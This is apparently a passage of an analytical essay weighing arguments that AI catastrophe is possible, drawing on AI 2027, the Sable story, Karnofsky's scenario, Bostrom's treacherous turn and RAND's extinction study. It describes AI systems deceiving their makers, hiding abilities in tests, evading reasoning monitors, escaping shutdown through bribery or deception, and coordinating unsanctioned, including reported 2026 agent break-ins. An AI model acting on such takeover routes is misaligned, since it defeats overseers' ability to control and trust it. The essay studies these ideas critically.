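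P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Breaking a hypothesis into cases tends to increase its support, because it reminds people of cases they had overlooked. Suppose "AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 for some listener and "no catastrophe" has 9, so the listener judges the probability of catastrophe to be 10%. If a speaker breaks catastrophe into three routes and its support doubles, the judged probability rises to 18%. If a sceptic then breaks "no catastrophe" into the ways people might prevent one, and that support doubles too, the probability returns to 10%. If only the sceptic speaks, it falls to about 5%. In each case, the listener has learned nothing new about AI, though they may have been reminded of something they had forgotten.

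That exception matters because the list can correct a real underestimate, as when someone estimating accidental deaths forgets about drowning. We can't tell from the theory whether the judgement before or after unpacking is closer to the truth.

The theory also has limits. It implies that the probabilities people assign to a hypothesis and its opposite add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

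Imagining an event can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's win-loss record did not differ. Asking people to explain the imagined event as well made no further difference in either experiment. If that holds for AI, a vivid picture of a takeover may raise people's belief that it will happen about as much as an account of how it would happen, even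 though only the account gives them something to check.

Later experiments agree with the main result. For example, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to think the event was more likely to happen to them. Factors besides vividness also matter. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) report that people believe more strongly in an imagined future event when it fits what they know about their own lives. Most of this research concerns elections, sport and personal events, and it measures how *likely* people think those events are, so it's only indirect evidence about whether they would call an AI catastrophe *possible*.

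We can take a danger too seriously because it is easy to picture, or not seriously enough because it is hard to picture. In the 1970s, biologists publicly raised the remote risk that newly created organisms might escape from their laboratories. According to an account that Slovic and colleagues quote, the scarier scenarios got the most publicity, and people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Slovic and colleagues also cite research on the opposite mistake, which found that people who live on flood plains have trouble imagining a flood worse than any they have seen, and so don't prepare for one. AI catastrophe could be like either case, and we can't tell which from how easily we can picture it.

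### AI 2027 as a forecast

Tversky and Kahneman also explain why it can make sense to publish a story that probably won't come true. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% is less likely to be right than one of 3% to 12%, but it may be more useful, because a good forecast has to risk being wrong.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes that risk for almost every month of its story. A fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents, each of which helps build the next. The agents take over the company's programming and then its research. Eventually, one secretly gives its successor goals the company doesn't want. In one of the two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases.

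The group's Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo say they worked hard to fill the story with "concrete, falsifiable predictions" so they could later compare its pace with reality and adjust their forecasts. They didn't present it as the most likely future in every respect. Scott Alexander, a co-author, told readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* to think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". That implies about a one in five chance of events moving at least this fast, and a much smaller chance of them also following the plot. Kokotajlo's median date for when AI would rapidly improve itself had already moved to 2028 before publication, though 2027 was still his single most likely year. Alexander added that the scenario was "not something we feel safe ruling out", which is a claim of epistemic possibility.

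The main early criticism was about speed, and some of it came from inside the project. FutureSearch (2025), a company that helped write the project's timeline forecast, had expected AI to take about three times as long to outperform the best human programmers as the other forecasters expected.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, worked out that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Some of the predictions they graded were:

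| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| An AI company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals in late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

They judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on pace, including the predictions that AI agents would begin to change programming and that agents for everyday errands would struggle to find users.

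The 65% depends on how the predictions are weighted. If every prediction counts equally, the average is 75%, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead. They were grading their own work, and a prediction for mid-2025 had only a few months to go wrong. But they did report an embarrassing error in a graph they had published. Because of that error, progress on the length of coding task that AI can handle was at only 66% of the pace on the graph, though it was at 104% of the pace in their model.

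Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey that tracked something close to the worldview behind *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that its respondents expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. The respondents also expected the leading AI companies to make only about half the revenue they did.

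At 65% of the story's pace, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### What AI 2027 shows about possibility

If 2027 ends without that jump, the story will have failed as a forecast, but the route it describes may still be open, depending on why the forecast failed. The route would still be open if companies only took longer than expected to build data centres. If AI turned out to be unable to do the research that the story needs, the route would be closed, along with every other route that includes that step.

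So far the grades cover the scenario's early steps. Revenue of $20 billion is weak evidence about whether an AI would deceive its makers, and even weaker evidence about whether it could defeat them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can grade the claim that a model "was aligned" until something goes properly wrong. Another reader doubted that scores on coding tasks show when AI could take over software engineering as a whole.

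In Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes a later step in the story, where an agent pretends to do its job while pursuing a goal of its own. He says that present models cheat at the task or break obvious rules to finish it, but by and large don't secretly work on something else. If that remains true, one AI can watch another without the two conspiring. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in 2026 fit this description because they were trying to solve a problem, though the break-in is still worrying. Barak accepts that secret scheming could emerge in more capable systems, and that ordinary failures could also do extreme harm. He thinks the scenario has become less likely, but that we can't yet rule it out.

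A critic can challenge a single step like this only because *AI 2027* spells it out. Barak also finds *AI 2027* "much more realistic" than the takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability and more on a chain of improving systems in believable institutions. The gradual chain is a good reason, because people can compare each link with systems that exist. The believable institutions are a weaker reason, because familiar offices and officials make almost any story feel realistic, and some of those details add no evidence that the story could happen.

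The detail is also uneven. *AI 2027* describes the rise of the agents almost month by month but covers the end of humanity in a few sentences, in which the AI releases its diseases and drones kill the survivors. Those sentences don't explain how the diseases get past every quarantine or how the drones find everyone who is hiding. To show that human extinction is practically possible, the story would need more detail there and could leave out much of what happens at OpenBrain.

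## Predicting the outcome without knowing the route

Anyone who knows chess can predict that a beginner will lose to the chess program Stockfish, but nobody can predict the moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence would be similar. If they are right, nobody could answer critics who ask how the AI would win, even if the danger were real.

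### Foreseeing the result but not the moves

Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. In a conflict, a side that is far more capable than its opponent tends to win.
2. The weaker side can't foresee the winning moves. A beginner who could predict every move Stockfish would make could play those moves and be as good as Stockfish.
3. A superintelligence would be far more capable than humanity and would come into conflict with it.

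Therefore we should expect it to win, and we should also expect to be unable to say how.

The prediction of catastrophe comes from the claims about superior ability and conflict. The claim about unforeseeable moves only explains why the prediction doesn't specify how the catastrophe would happen.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a superintelligence would defeat us in a conflict. The listener also thinks that if it would, there is a 90% chance that nobody today could describe a route that works. If it would not, there is no working route to describe. Learning that nobody has described one should then lower the 30% only to about 28%. If the listener instead thinks people would have had an even chance of finding a working route if one existed, the estimate should fall to about 18%.

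So being unable to say how an AI would win may be only very weak evidence against the danger, but it is never evidence for it. Someone who becomes more convinced on hearing "of course you can't see how" has made a mistake, because people would also be unable to see how if the AI were going to lose.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "hard calls" from "easy calls", according to a review by Adler. A hard call is a prediction that small changes in the world could overturn, such as when somebody will build superintelligence, by what method, or by what steps it would kill people. The book makes no such predictions. An easy call is about where a process ends up, whatever path it takes. For example, an ice cube in a cup of water will melt, though nobody can predict how each molecule will move.

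Yudkowsky had reasoned this way before. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a 2023 post from MIRI, the institute he co-founded, quotes a listener's comment on a four-hour interview with him. The interviewer kept asking for predictions about the near future, and the listener thought Yudkowsky was right to refuse, since knowing that many paths lead to one end doesn't tell anyone which path events will take. MIRI concedes that this is not a conclusive argument for a high probability of disaster, since many things have to go right at once for a rocket launch to succeed, and NASA's launches usually succeed.

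### The story of Sable

The middle of the book is a story about one possible route. A company called Galvanic has an AI named Sable work on hard math problems for sixteen hours, using 200,000 chips. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the story with the group's video version, quotes several passages. Sable reasons in strings of numbers instead of English, and its way of thinking changes so much that an alarm meant to catch escape plans fails to go off. It then solves some of the problems in a way that makes the next round of training strengthen the thoughts it wants to keep.

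Scott Alexander summarises the rest in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Galvanic releases a weaker version to the public, and some copies find one another and steal the company's model. They rent computers with stolen cryptocurrency, get help from people who believe Sable is their boyfriend, and set up robot factories and weapons laboratories. Sable releases a virus that seems like a light cold but gives people an average of twelve kinds of cancer a month later. People give Sable huge amounts of computing power to look for cures and use AI to replace sick workers. Sable makes itself superintelligent. Once it has robots or nanotechnology to keep its power on, it no longer needs people, and it kills them or lets them die as waste heat from its factories boils the oceans.

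The story deals better than most with the objection that an AI would need people to maintain the data centres it runs on. Sable doesn't kill everyone at the start for this reason. It needs people until it can replace them, and the disease gives them a reason to help it do so.

Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, still found the story "unnecessarily dramatic". He objects mainly to "parallel scaling", an invented technique that makes a single AI much smarter when it runs on more chips. This lets one AI go from safe to dangerous almost at once, whereas Alexander expects many competing AIs to improve over years. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares should have argued for the technique if they consider it likely. He also says every extra twist gives readers another chance to find the story crazy.

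Yudkowsky and Soares answer such complaints on the book's website. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they say that Sable's route is an arbitrary choice among many that lead to the same outcome, and that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* adds that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of events. They invite unpersuaded readers to write their own detailed story, and say that optimistic stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak.

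If the argument doesn't depend on the story, mistakes in the story don't weaken it, but the story also adds no evidence. The video version replaces Sable's single enormous mind with many separate copies that reason in words, much like present models, which shows that the plot doesn't depend on parallel scaling. That answers part of Alexander's complaint, but it isn't evidence that real events would lead to the same end, because writers can choose how their stories end.

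Other reviewers thought the book left too much unproved. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that it relies on vague theoretical arguments illustrated with parables. A review in Lawfare says the book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would overthrow humanity, among other questions. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* objects on more practical grounds that even slightly different takeover stories call for different research and policies. People who want to prevent a catastrophe therefore need to know how it might happen, unlike a chess player who is going to lose anyway.

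### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave an argument in 2022 that doesn't depend on superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he imagines that in about 2036 a company trains an AI that can do more or less anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training the AI would take far more computing power than running it, so Karnofsky estimates that the company could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to pay for more computers, until there were billions of them.

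Karnofsky asks readers to assume that these AIs would work together to overthrow humanity, and argues only that they could succeed. He says they could get around people switching off their servers by bribing, deceiving or threatening people into renting servers for them, or by fooling a company into thinking the AIs were doing its work. They could then build weapons on property they controlled, until people were as hesitant to attack it as they now are to attack many small countries.

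Karnofsky's scenario, in which the AIs are only about as clever as people, answers sceptics whose main point is that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. But it also removes the best excuse for leaving out the route, because people should be able to work out what such AIs would do. Karnofsky describes much of the route, but he is vaguest about the most important step, where he says that a large population of AIs would "likely be able to find some way" to be safe from shutdown.

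Having several hundred million AIs would be less decisive than it sounds. The United States has roughly that many people, and it could hardly defeat the rest of the world combined, even though it starts with an army and its own territory. The AIs would start with neither, and Karnofsky accepts that people could attack the few places where most of the servers are if the threat became obvious. The AIs would therefore have to stay hidden while they grew.

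They would also have to cooperate, and there is now some evidence that AI agents can do so without permission. The evaluator METR found in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board before that summer's break-in. The break-in seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how a test was scored. That is very different from a shared plan to overthrow humanity, but Karnofsky's assumption that copies could coordinate now looks less strange than it did in 2022.

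### Why chess is so predictable

We know that Stockfish beats people because chess programs have beaten even the best players for many years, not because someone worked it out from a general theory of intelligence. People have also seen countless ice cubes melt, and physicists can explain why. We have neither a record of past results nor a well-tested theory for a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence.

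Chess also has features that make superior skill decisive. The rules never change, both players know what counts as winning, and they start with equal forces. If Stockfish had only its king and pawns against a full set of pieces, an ordinary club player would beat it. In a conflict with humanity, an early AI would also start with far weaker forces, and being much cleverer than us might not make up for that.

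In some games, extra ability stops helping. An adult who knows how to play noughts and crosses can always get at least a draw, even against a superintelligence. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that a conflict over the world would be more like chess than noughts and crosses.

The real world has no list of legal moves, which may make the stronger side's victory more likely than in chess, even though it makes the comparison less exact. A beginner at chess can see every move that Stockfish is allowed to make, but a far better scientist might use a weapon that nobody else knew was possible. Yudkowsky and Soares point to 6 August 1945, when the public first learned of the atomic bomb. But the United States needed more than 100,000 workers and enormous factories to build the bomb, and an AI might also need a lot of industry to build a weapon that surprised the world.

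### Ability, conflict and physical limits

A superintelligence would be better than people at mental tasks, but winning a war also depends on things like soldiers and fuel. Adler reports that Timothy B. Lee, who is sceptical of catastrophic risk, fully expects an AI to escape from a laboratory at some point, spread across the internet and do significant damage. But Lee doubts that it could cause extinction, partly because he doubts that such high intelligence makes so much difference.

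Defining a superintelligence as an AI that would win any conflict with humanity would not answer Lee. Anyone who doubted that an AI could defeat us would then doubt that people could build a superintelligence.

But as Sotala pointed out, an AI would not have to be better than us at everything. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* cites Stockfish, which misjudges some positions, such as ones where extra pieces don't lead to a win, yet still beats any human. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise suggest in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* that being much better than us in one or two respects might be enough. They may be right, but they would have to say which respects, and why people couldn't make up for the difference.

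The argument also assumes that the AI would be working against us. Stockfish plays against you because programmers built it to play chess, whereas a company would presumably try to build an AI that helps people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training doesn't let developers precisely control what an AI ends up wanting. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for fat and sugar because such food kept their ancestors alive. Nobody could have predicted from that history that people would prefer ice cream frozen. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what a superintelligence would want, only that it would achieve its goals best without happy, thriving humans.

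That is a bold claim about nearly all the goals an AI might have, and the book needs it because its title says that *everyone* dies if *anyone* builds superintelligence. Showing that AI catastrophe is *possible* requires only a claim about goals that is much easier to accept, namely that some AI could have goals that conflict with ours, either because its developers made a mistake or because somebody gave it such goals deliberately. The claim about ability is harder to avoid, since an AI that wants to defeat us but can't would not cause a catastrophe.

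Physical limits probably don't rule out machines that think far better than people. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software alone could have the same effect as multiplying computing power by about ten trillion. But faster thinking doesn't speed up everything, since bacteria still take time to grow and factories still take time to build. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* holds that the chess program AlphaZero would very likely beat all the world's grandmasters working together, but also uses chess to argue that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent.

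Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss a more basic objection by the political scientist James Fearon, who asks how we can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we can't currently conceive of. They answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. For example, people before modern medicine could hardly have conceived of viruses, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk.

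Their answer is correct, but it only removes an objection. If a superintelligence is so far beyond us that we can't say anything about what it would do, we can't say that it would win either. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires that we can foresee its victory but not its moves. This is possible in chess because we know how strong Stockfish is. The comparison justifies leaving out the route only once people have shown that the AI would be strong enough to win.

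### The treacherous turn

Chess players learned how strong computers were by playing against them. Developers can similarly learn about an AI by testing it in a closed environment before releasing it. If it behaves well in many realistic tests, they might reasonably conclude that it is safe.

Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that this conclusion could be badly wrong. An AI with goals that people wouldn't accept has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because people would otherwise stop it. It would show its real goals only once it was too strong to be stopped. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. He added that such an AI might deliberately fail some of the harder tests to hide how capable it was.

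Soon after Bostrom's book came out, John Danaher, who teaches law in Galway, worried on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, that no amount of evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. He guessed that Bostrom would heavily discount the risk if there were a lot of evidence that an AI was safe, but he couldn't find that qualification in the chapter.

*Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) compares Bostrom's reasoning with sceptical theism, a position in the philosophy of religion. A common argument against God's existence is that a good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it, and much suffering doesn't seem to meet that condition. In William Rowe's example, a deer burns in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. Sceptical theists reply that we can't conclude that such suffering is pointless, because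 God understands far more than we do and may have reasons beyond our grasp.

Danaher points out that both replies reject an inference from how things seem to how they are. The deer's suffering may serve a purpose even though it seems pointless, and the AI may be dangerous even though it seems harmless. Both replies also appeal to a being that understands much more than we do. He admits some differences, such as that God, unlike an AI, is supposed to have unlimited power and knowledge.

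Critics of sceptical theism say that it proves too much. Suppose a sceptical theist walking through a wood finds a badly injured child tied to a tree. Almost anyone would help, but a person who has no idea whether suffering serves a greater good should also have no idea whether to stop it. Sceptical theists have replies to this, and Danaher takes no side on whether they succeed.

Danaher thinks the treacherous turn may cause a similar problem, though only for our beliefs about AI. If an AI could hide its abilities as well as Bostrom imagines, one might already be doing so. Danaher's examples were Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson, the computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He draws two opposing arguments from the possibility of hidden abilities.

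### The reductio and the a fortiori

A reductio attacks an idea by showing that it leads to something absurd. Danaher's version is:

1. We should abandon or revise any idea that commits us to absurd beliefs.
2. The treacherous turn commits us to absurd beliefs.

Therefore we should abandon or revise it.

Danaher defends the second premise by pointing out that engineers constantly rely on past tests to judge how a machine will behave, and that this has worked reasonably well so far. He also compares Bostrom with Hume, who pointed out that past sunrises don't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume had a point, but nobody lives as if tomorrow's sunrise were in doubt. Danaher concludes that the AI debate has an "absurdly low modal standard", meaning that people give great weight to outlandish scenarios that are merely possible. If his argument succeeds, we could go on relying on careful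 tests, but AI could still be dangerous.

The other argument is a fortiori, meaning that anyone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning should accept an even stronger conclusion. Perhaps the scenarios seem outlandish only because we are used to what beings like us can do. If so, Bostrom is right to take them seriously but isn't worried enough, and we should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system is already waiting for its chance. Pointing to the benefits of AI doesn't answer this argument, because an AI biding its time would also provide benefits at first.

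Danaher suggests one reason to find the a fortiori argument more persuasive for AI than the reductio. If God made everything, then everything we observe is evidence about God's intentions. We get much less evidence about an AI's intentions from observing it in a test environment. But Danaher doesn't choose between the arguments, and says that people in the debate need to decide what their modal standard should be.

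The comparison with Hume seems unfair to Bostrom. An AI with bad goals would have a reason to behave differently once it was strong, whereas the sun has no reason to behave differently tomorrow. In September 2015, for example, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and made the cars run more cleanly during them. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. After that, it wasn't absurd to distrust Volkswagen's laboratory results, and doing so didn't require distrusting every machine.

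Both of Danaher's arguments are strongest if an AI can hide its goals perfectly. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of being treacherous. Suppose also that a harmless AI always passes a safety test, while a treacherous one has a 50% chance of failing each test. If the AI passes five independent tests, the chance that it is treacherous drops to about 0.3%. If a treacherous AI has only a 10% chance of failing each test, the chance drops to about 6%, and if it never fails, the chance stays at 10%. Tests therefore remain useful unless the AI's deception is nearly perfect, and researchers can study how well it deceives.

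The mathematician Olle Häggström, who was strongly influenced by Bostrom, responded to Danaher on his blog in June 2015. He first thought the comparison was unfair, because sceptical theists believe we are in this hopeless position now, whereas Bostrom was describing a possible future. He gave up this reply when he reached Danaher's point that a deceptive AI might already exist. He called the parallel "highly worrying" and said he didn't know what to make of it. In a 2017 footnote, he asked what evidence there was that a superintelligent AI wasn't already biding its time.

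Häggström may have given up too quickly. An AI needs considerable ability to hide what it can do, and we have evidence of a system's ability besides its behavior in tests. Watson's engineers knew how it worked and what they had built it to do, and none of that suggested it could plan a long deception. This evidence is weaker for present models, because developers train them without designing each ability.

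### Models that recognise tests

When Danaher wrote, AIs that could recognise a test and behave differently because of it were mostly a thought experiment. Rendall and colleagues now report that the most advanced systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour as a result.

Developers describe related behaviour in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes two of these in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* and *Fable and Mythos 5.2: The System Card*, both from November 2026. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic describes a training episode in which Claude Mythos 5.2 reasoned about how its answer might affect its later training. The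 model seemed to dismiss this consideration, but still gave the answer it predicted its trainers expected instead of the one it had judged right. Anthropic did not judge the episode misaligned and saw no wider pattern of self-preservation.

AI systems can recognise tests and sometimes behave differently in them, so one part of Bostrom's story has come true. This weakens the reductio, because it is no longer absurd to doubt that a model that behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere. Developers have to make their tests harder to recognise, or look for evidence inside the model.

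The rest of the story has much less support. In a treacherous turn, the AI behaves well *in order to* protect goals that its makers would reject, and keeps this up until it is strong enough to win. But a model might behave better in tests simply because its training rewarded good behaviour in similar situations. Even if a model did have hidden goals, that would not show that it could defeat humanity.

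The a fortiori argument doesn't gain much support either. Researchers noticed this behaviour, so these models are not perfect deceivers. That is somewhat reassuring, though researchers can't know how many cases they have missed.

In a passage of the Sable story that AI in Context quotes, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but chooses not to because it doesn't want the attention. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reported that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof found with Claude. An AI has since used the ability that Yudkowsky and Soares imagined, and used it openly, which is slight evidence against the idea that very capable systems will hide what they can do. The evidence is only slight because a system could reveal a talent for mathematics and still hide something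 else.

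## Step-by-step pathways and the barriers that could stop them

Yudkowsky and Soares leave out the route to catastrophe because they think nobody could foresee it. By contrast, people who assess the safety of chemical plants and power stations write down how an accident could start and unfold, and what might stop it at each step. Several researchers have tried to do the same for AI catastrophe.

### An argument for every arrow

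Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out a demanding version of this approach. For a catastrophe that begins with an acute event, they give a sequence that runs roughly as follows:

hazard involving AI → effects in the real world → spread on a large scale → failed intervention → catastrophe for civilisation → failed recovery → permanent outcome

They say every arrow needs its own argument, from evidence or theory, because support for one step doesn't automatically support the next. Showing that an AI could break into a power company supports only the first of the six arrows. The order isn't fixed, since some steps can happen together and a pathway can begin partway along.

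Their sequence can be tried on the longer story from earlier, in which copies of one AI run several governments' power grids:

| Stage | In the story | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The copies coordinate in secret | Monitoring software without the flaw they exploit |
| Real-world effects | They lock out the human operators | Manual controls |
| Spread | They do this in several countries at once | Countries that use a different system |
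| Failed intervention | Nobody can disconnect them | Engineers who cut the cables to their data centres |
| Catastrophe | Whole regions lose power for weeks | Generators, stored food, help from abroad |
| Failed recovery | Governments give in for good | A later revolt, or new grids without the AI |

The first two rows have some precedent, but the fourth and sixth have almost none. The third row depends on the story's assumption that several governments bought the same AI, which people can investigate by looking at what governments buy. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that when essential institutions share a model or its infrastructure, their failures may happen together instead of one at a time.

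Barriers can also fail together. A long blackout would cut off telephones, hampering both the engineers trying to disconnect the AI and the people trying to rebuild afterwards. So it would be a mistake to multiply the six chances of failure as if they were independent, or to judge a barrier without considering the earlier steps.

To show that the pathway is possible, an advocate only has to show that each barrier really could fail in those circumstances. A critic who expects such a table to show that each barrier would *probably* fail is asking too much.

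Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that catastrophe doesn't follow from intelligence alone. An AI that is brilliant at mathematics may have little influence beyond the setting in which people use it. They also consider whether the system can act without approval, access tools and networks, keep itself running, and strategize well. They don't treat every item as necessary, since a system that can't act without approval could still help a person who wanted to do harm. Timothy B. Lee questioned whether superintelligence would make so much difference, and their list identifies what else may matter.

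### Why severe disruption is not enough

Sienicki and Sienicki recognise the same three permanent outcomes as the definition used here: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of control. They insist that each needs its own argument, and that evidence of terrible damage alone doesn't provide one.

Extinction is the hardest outcome to establish. People live on every continent, and some depend very little on electricity or trade. A disaster that destroyed every government would still leave many of these people alive, so an argument for extinction must also identify what would kill them. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from the survival of a group that can no longer have children. Such a group would probably die out, but showing this requires further assumptions about biology and the survivors' remaining technology.

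A collapse can last for centuries without being irreversible. Rome had perhaps a million inhabitants in the second century, and no city in western Europe reached that size again until London did in about 1800. Someone in Rome in the year 700 could have called the collapse irreversible and been wrong. To show that a collapse caused by AI would be irreversible, a storyteller has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild, not just why they hadn't rebuilt yet.

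The same distinction appears in the way Sienicki and Sienicki divide up the probability:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Here E is any of the three permanent outcomes, C is a civilisation-wide catastrophe, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes if C happens. If C has a 10% chance and Q is 95%, the first term is only 0.5%. Even excellent evidence for the 10% may provide no information about Q. The last term covers permanent outcomes that arrive without such a catastrophe, including the gradual scenarios below.

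### RAND's attempt to rule out extinction

In 2025 a team at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied only the extinction case. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. The three researchers, who were sceptical about AI risk, assumed that an AI would try to kill everyone and asked whether it could succeed using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change.

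They concluded that nuclear weapons would most likely not be enough. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, it couldn't target everybody directly or contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. Some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population.

The team found disease harder to dismiss and judged that it could plausibly cause extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 8,000 survivors, it would have to spare just one person in a million. The number of survivors isn't all that matters, though, because people scattered across the world in ones and twos might not find each other. The main obstacle the team found was that some communities would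 isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them somehow.

Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that enough of them could leave the Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to arrange their production on a huge scale without anyone stopping it.

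According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these means. It would have to aim at extinction, control the relevant physical systems, hide its actions and persuade people to help it, and keep operating without people to support it. Vermeer thinks it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises the report as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause great devastation if people programmed it to do so and gave it enough access and authority.

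The sceptical team set out to defend the claim that extinction by AI can't be made convincing, but couldn't quite do it. Vermeer concludes that causing extinction would be very hard for an AI, but that the idea isn't absurd. The work on disease and gases supports the claim that extinction is *physically* possible, since it concerns what biology and chemistry allow. It gives much less support to the claim that extinction is *practically* possible, which depends on whether anyone could build an AI with all four abilities. The team didn't show how to do that.

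The study also leaves two large gaps on the other side, because it examines only three methods and extinction is only one kind of AI catastrophe. An AI could take control without hunting down the last few thousand people. Germany took Denmark within a few hours in 1940 and killed very few Danes in doing so, because the Danish government saw that it couldn't win and surrendered. An AI that gained control this way could take as long as it liked over whatever came next. But Denmark was free again five years later, after other countries had defeated Germany, so an advocate of this route has to explain why no one outside the AI's control would be left to defeat it.

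The first of RAND's four conditions may be too strict. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, and that seems right for these three methods, where somebody has to keep going until the last survivors are dead. But this condition would exclude by definition the end of the Sable story, where people can die as a side effect of the AI's factories.

### An early fault tree

RAND's four conditions have a predecessor in the fault tree that Barrett and Baum drew up in 2016. It covers one type of scenario, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself until it is superintelligent and can dominate the world. Near the top are six conditions, all of which must hold:

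- It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent in this way.
- People build an AI that can start the process.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It doesn't arrive at safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, because they thought estimating them properly would take much more research. Their diagram was useful mainly for showing where people could intervene, for example with boards that review risky projects or with other AIs that keep the first one in check.

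The first condition is itself a claim about what is possible, and Barrett and Baum report that researchers disagree about it. A fault tree can show that a conclusion depends on such a claim, but it provides no evidence for the claim. The tree also goes directly from an AI with overwhelming power and unsafe goals to a catastrophe, omitting several of Sienicki and Sienicki's arrows, including the ones about spread and recovery.

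Barrett and Baum assume in their model that humanity's losing control of its destiny isn't catastrophic in itself. The definition used here counts a permanent loss of control as a catastrophe. The first three conditions might then be enough, since an AI able to dominate the world might leave people with no lasting control even if it treated them kindly. Two people could therefore accept the same tree but disagree about how many barriers could prevent a catastrophe.

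### When there is no attack

All of these methods suit a catastrophe that begins with an identifiable event, but they are harder to apply if people lose control so slowly that nobody can say when it happened. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a separate sequence for this case: people hand over important decisions, their real influence shrinks, they lose every realistic means of getting it back, and the loss becomes permanent. The first step alone proves little, because people delegate decisions all the time and can usually take them back.

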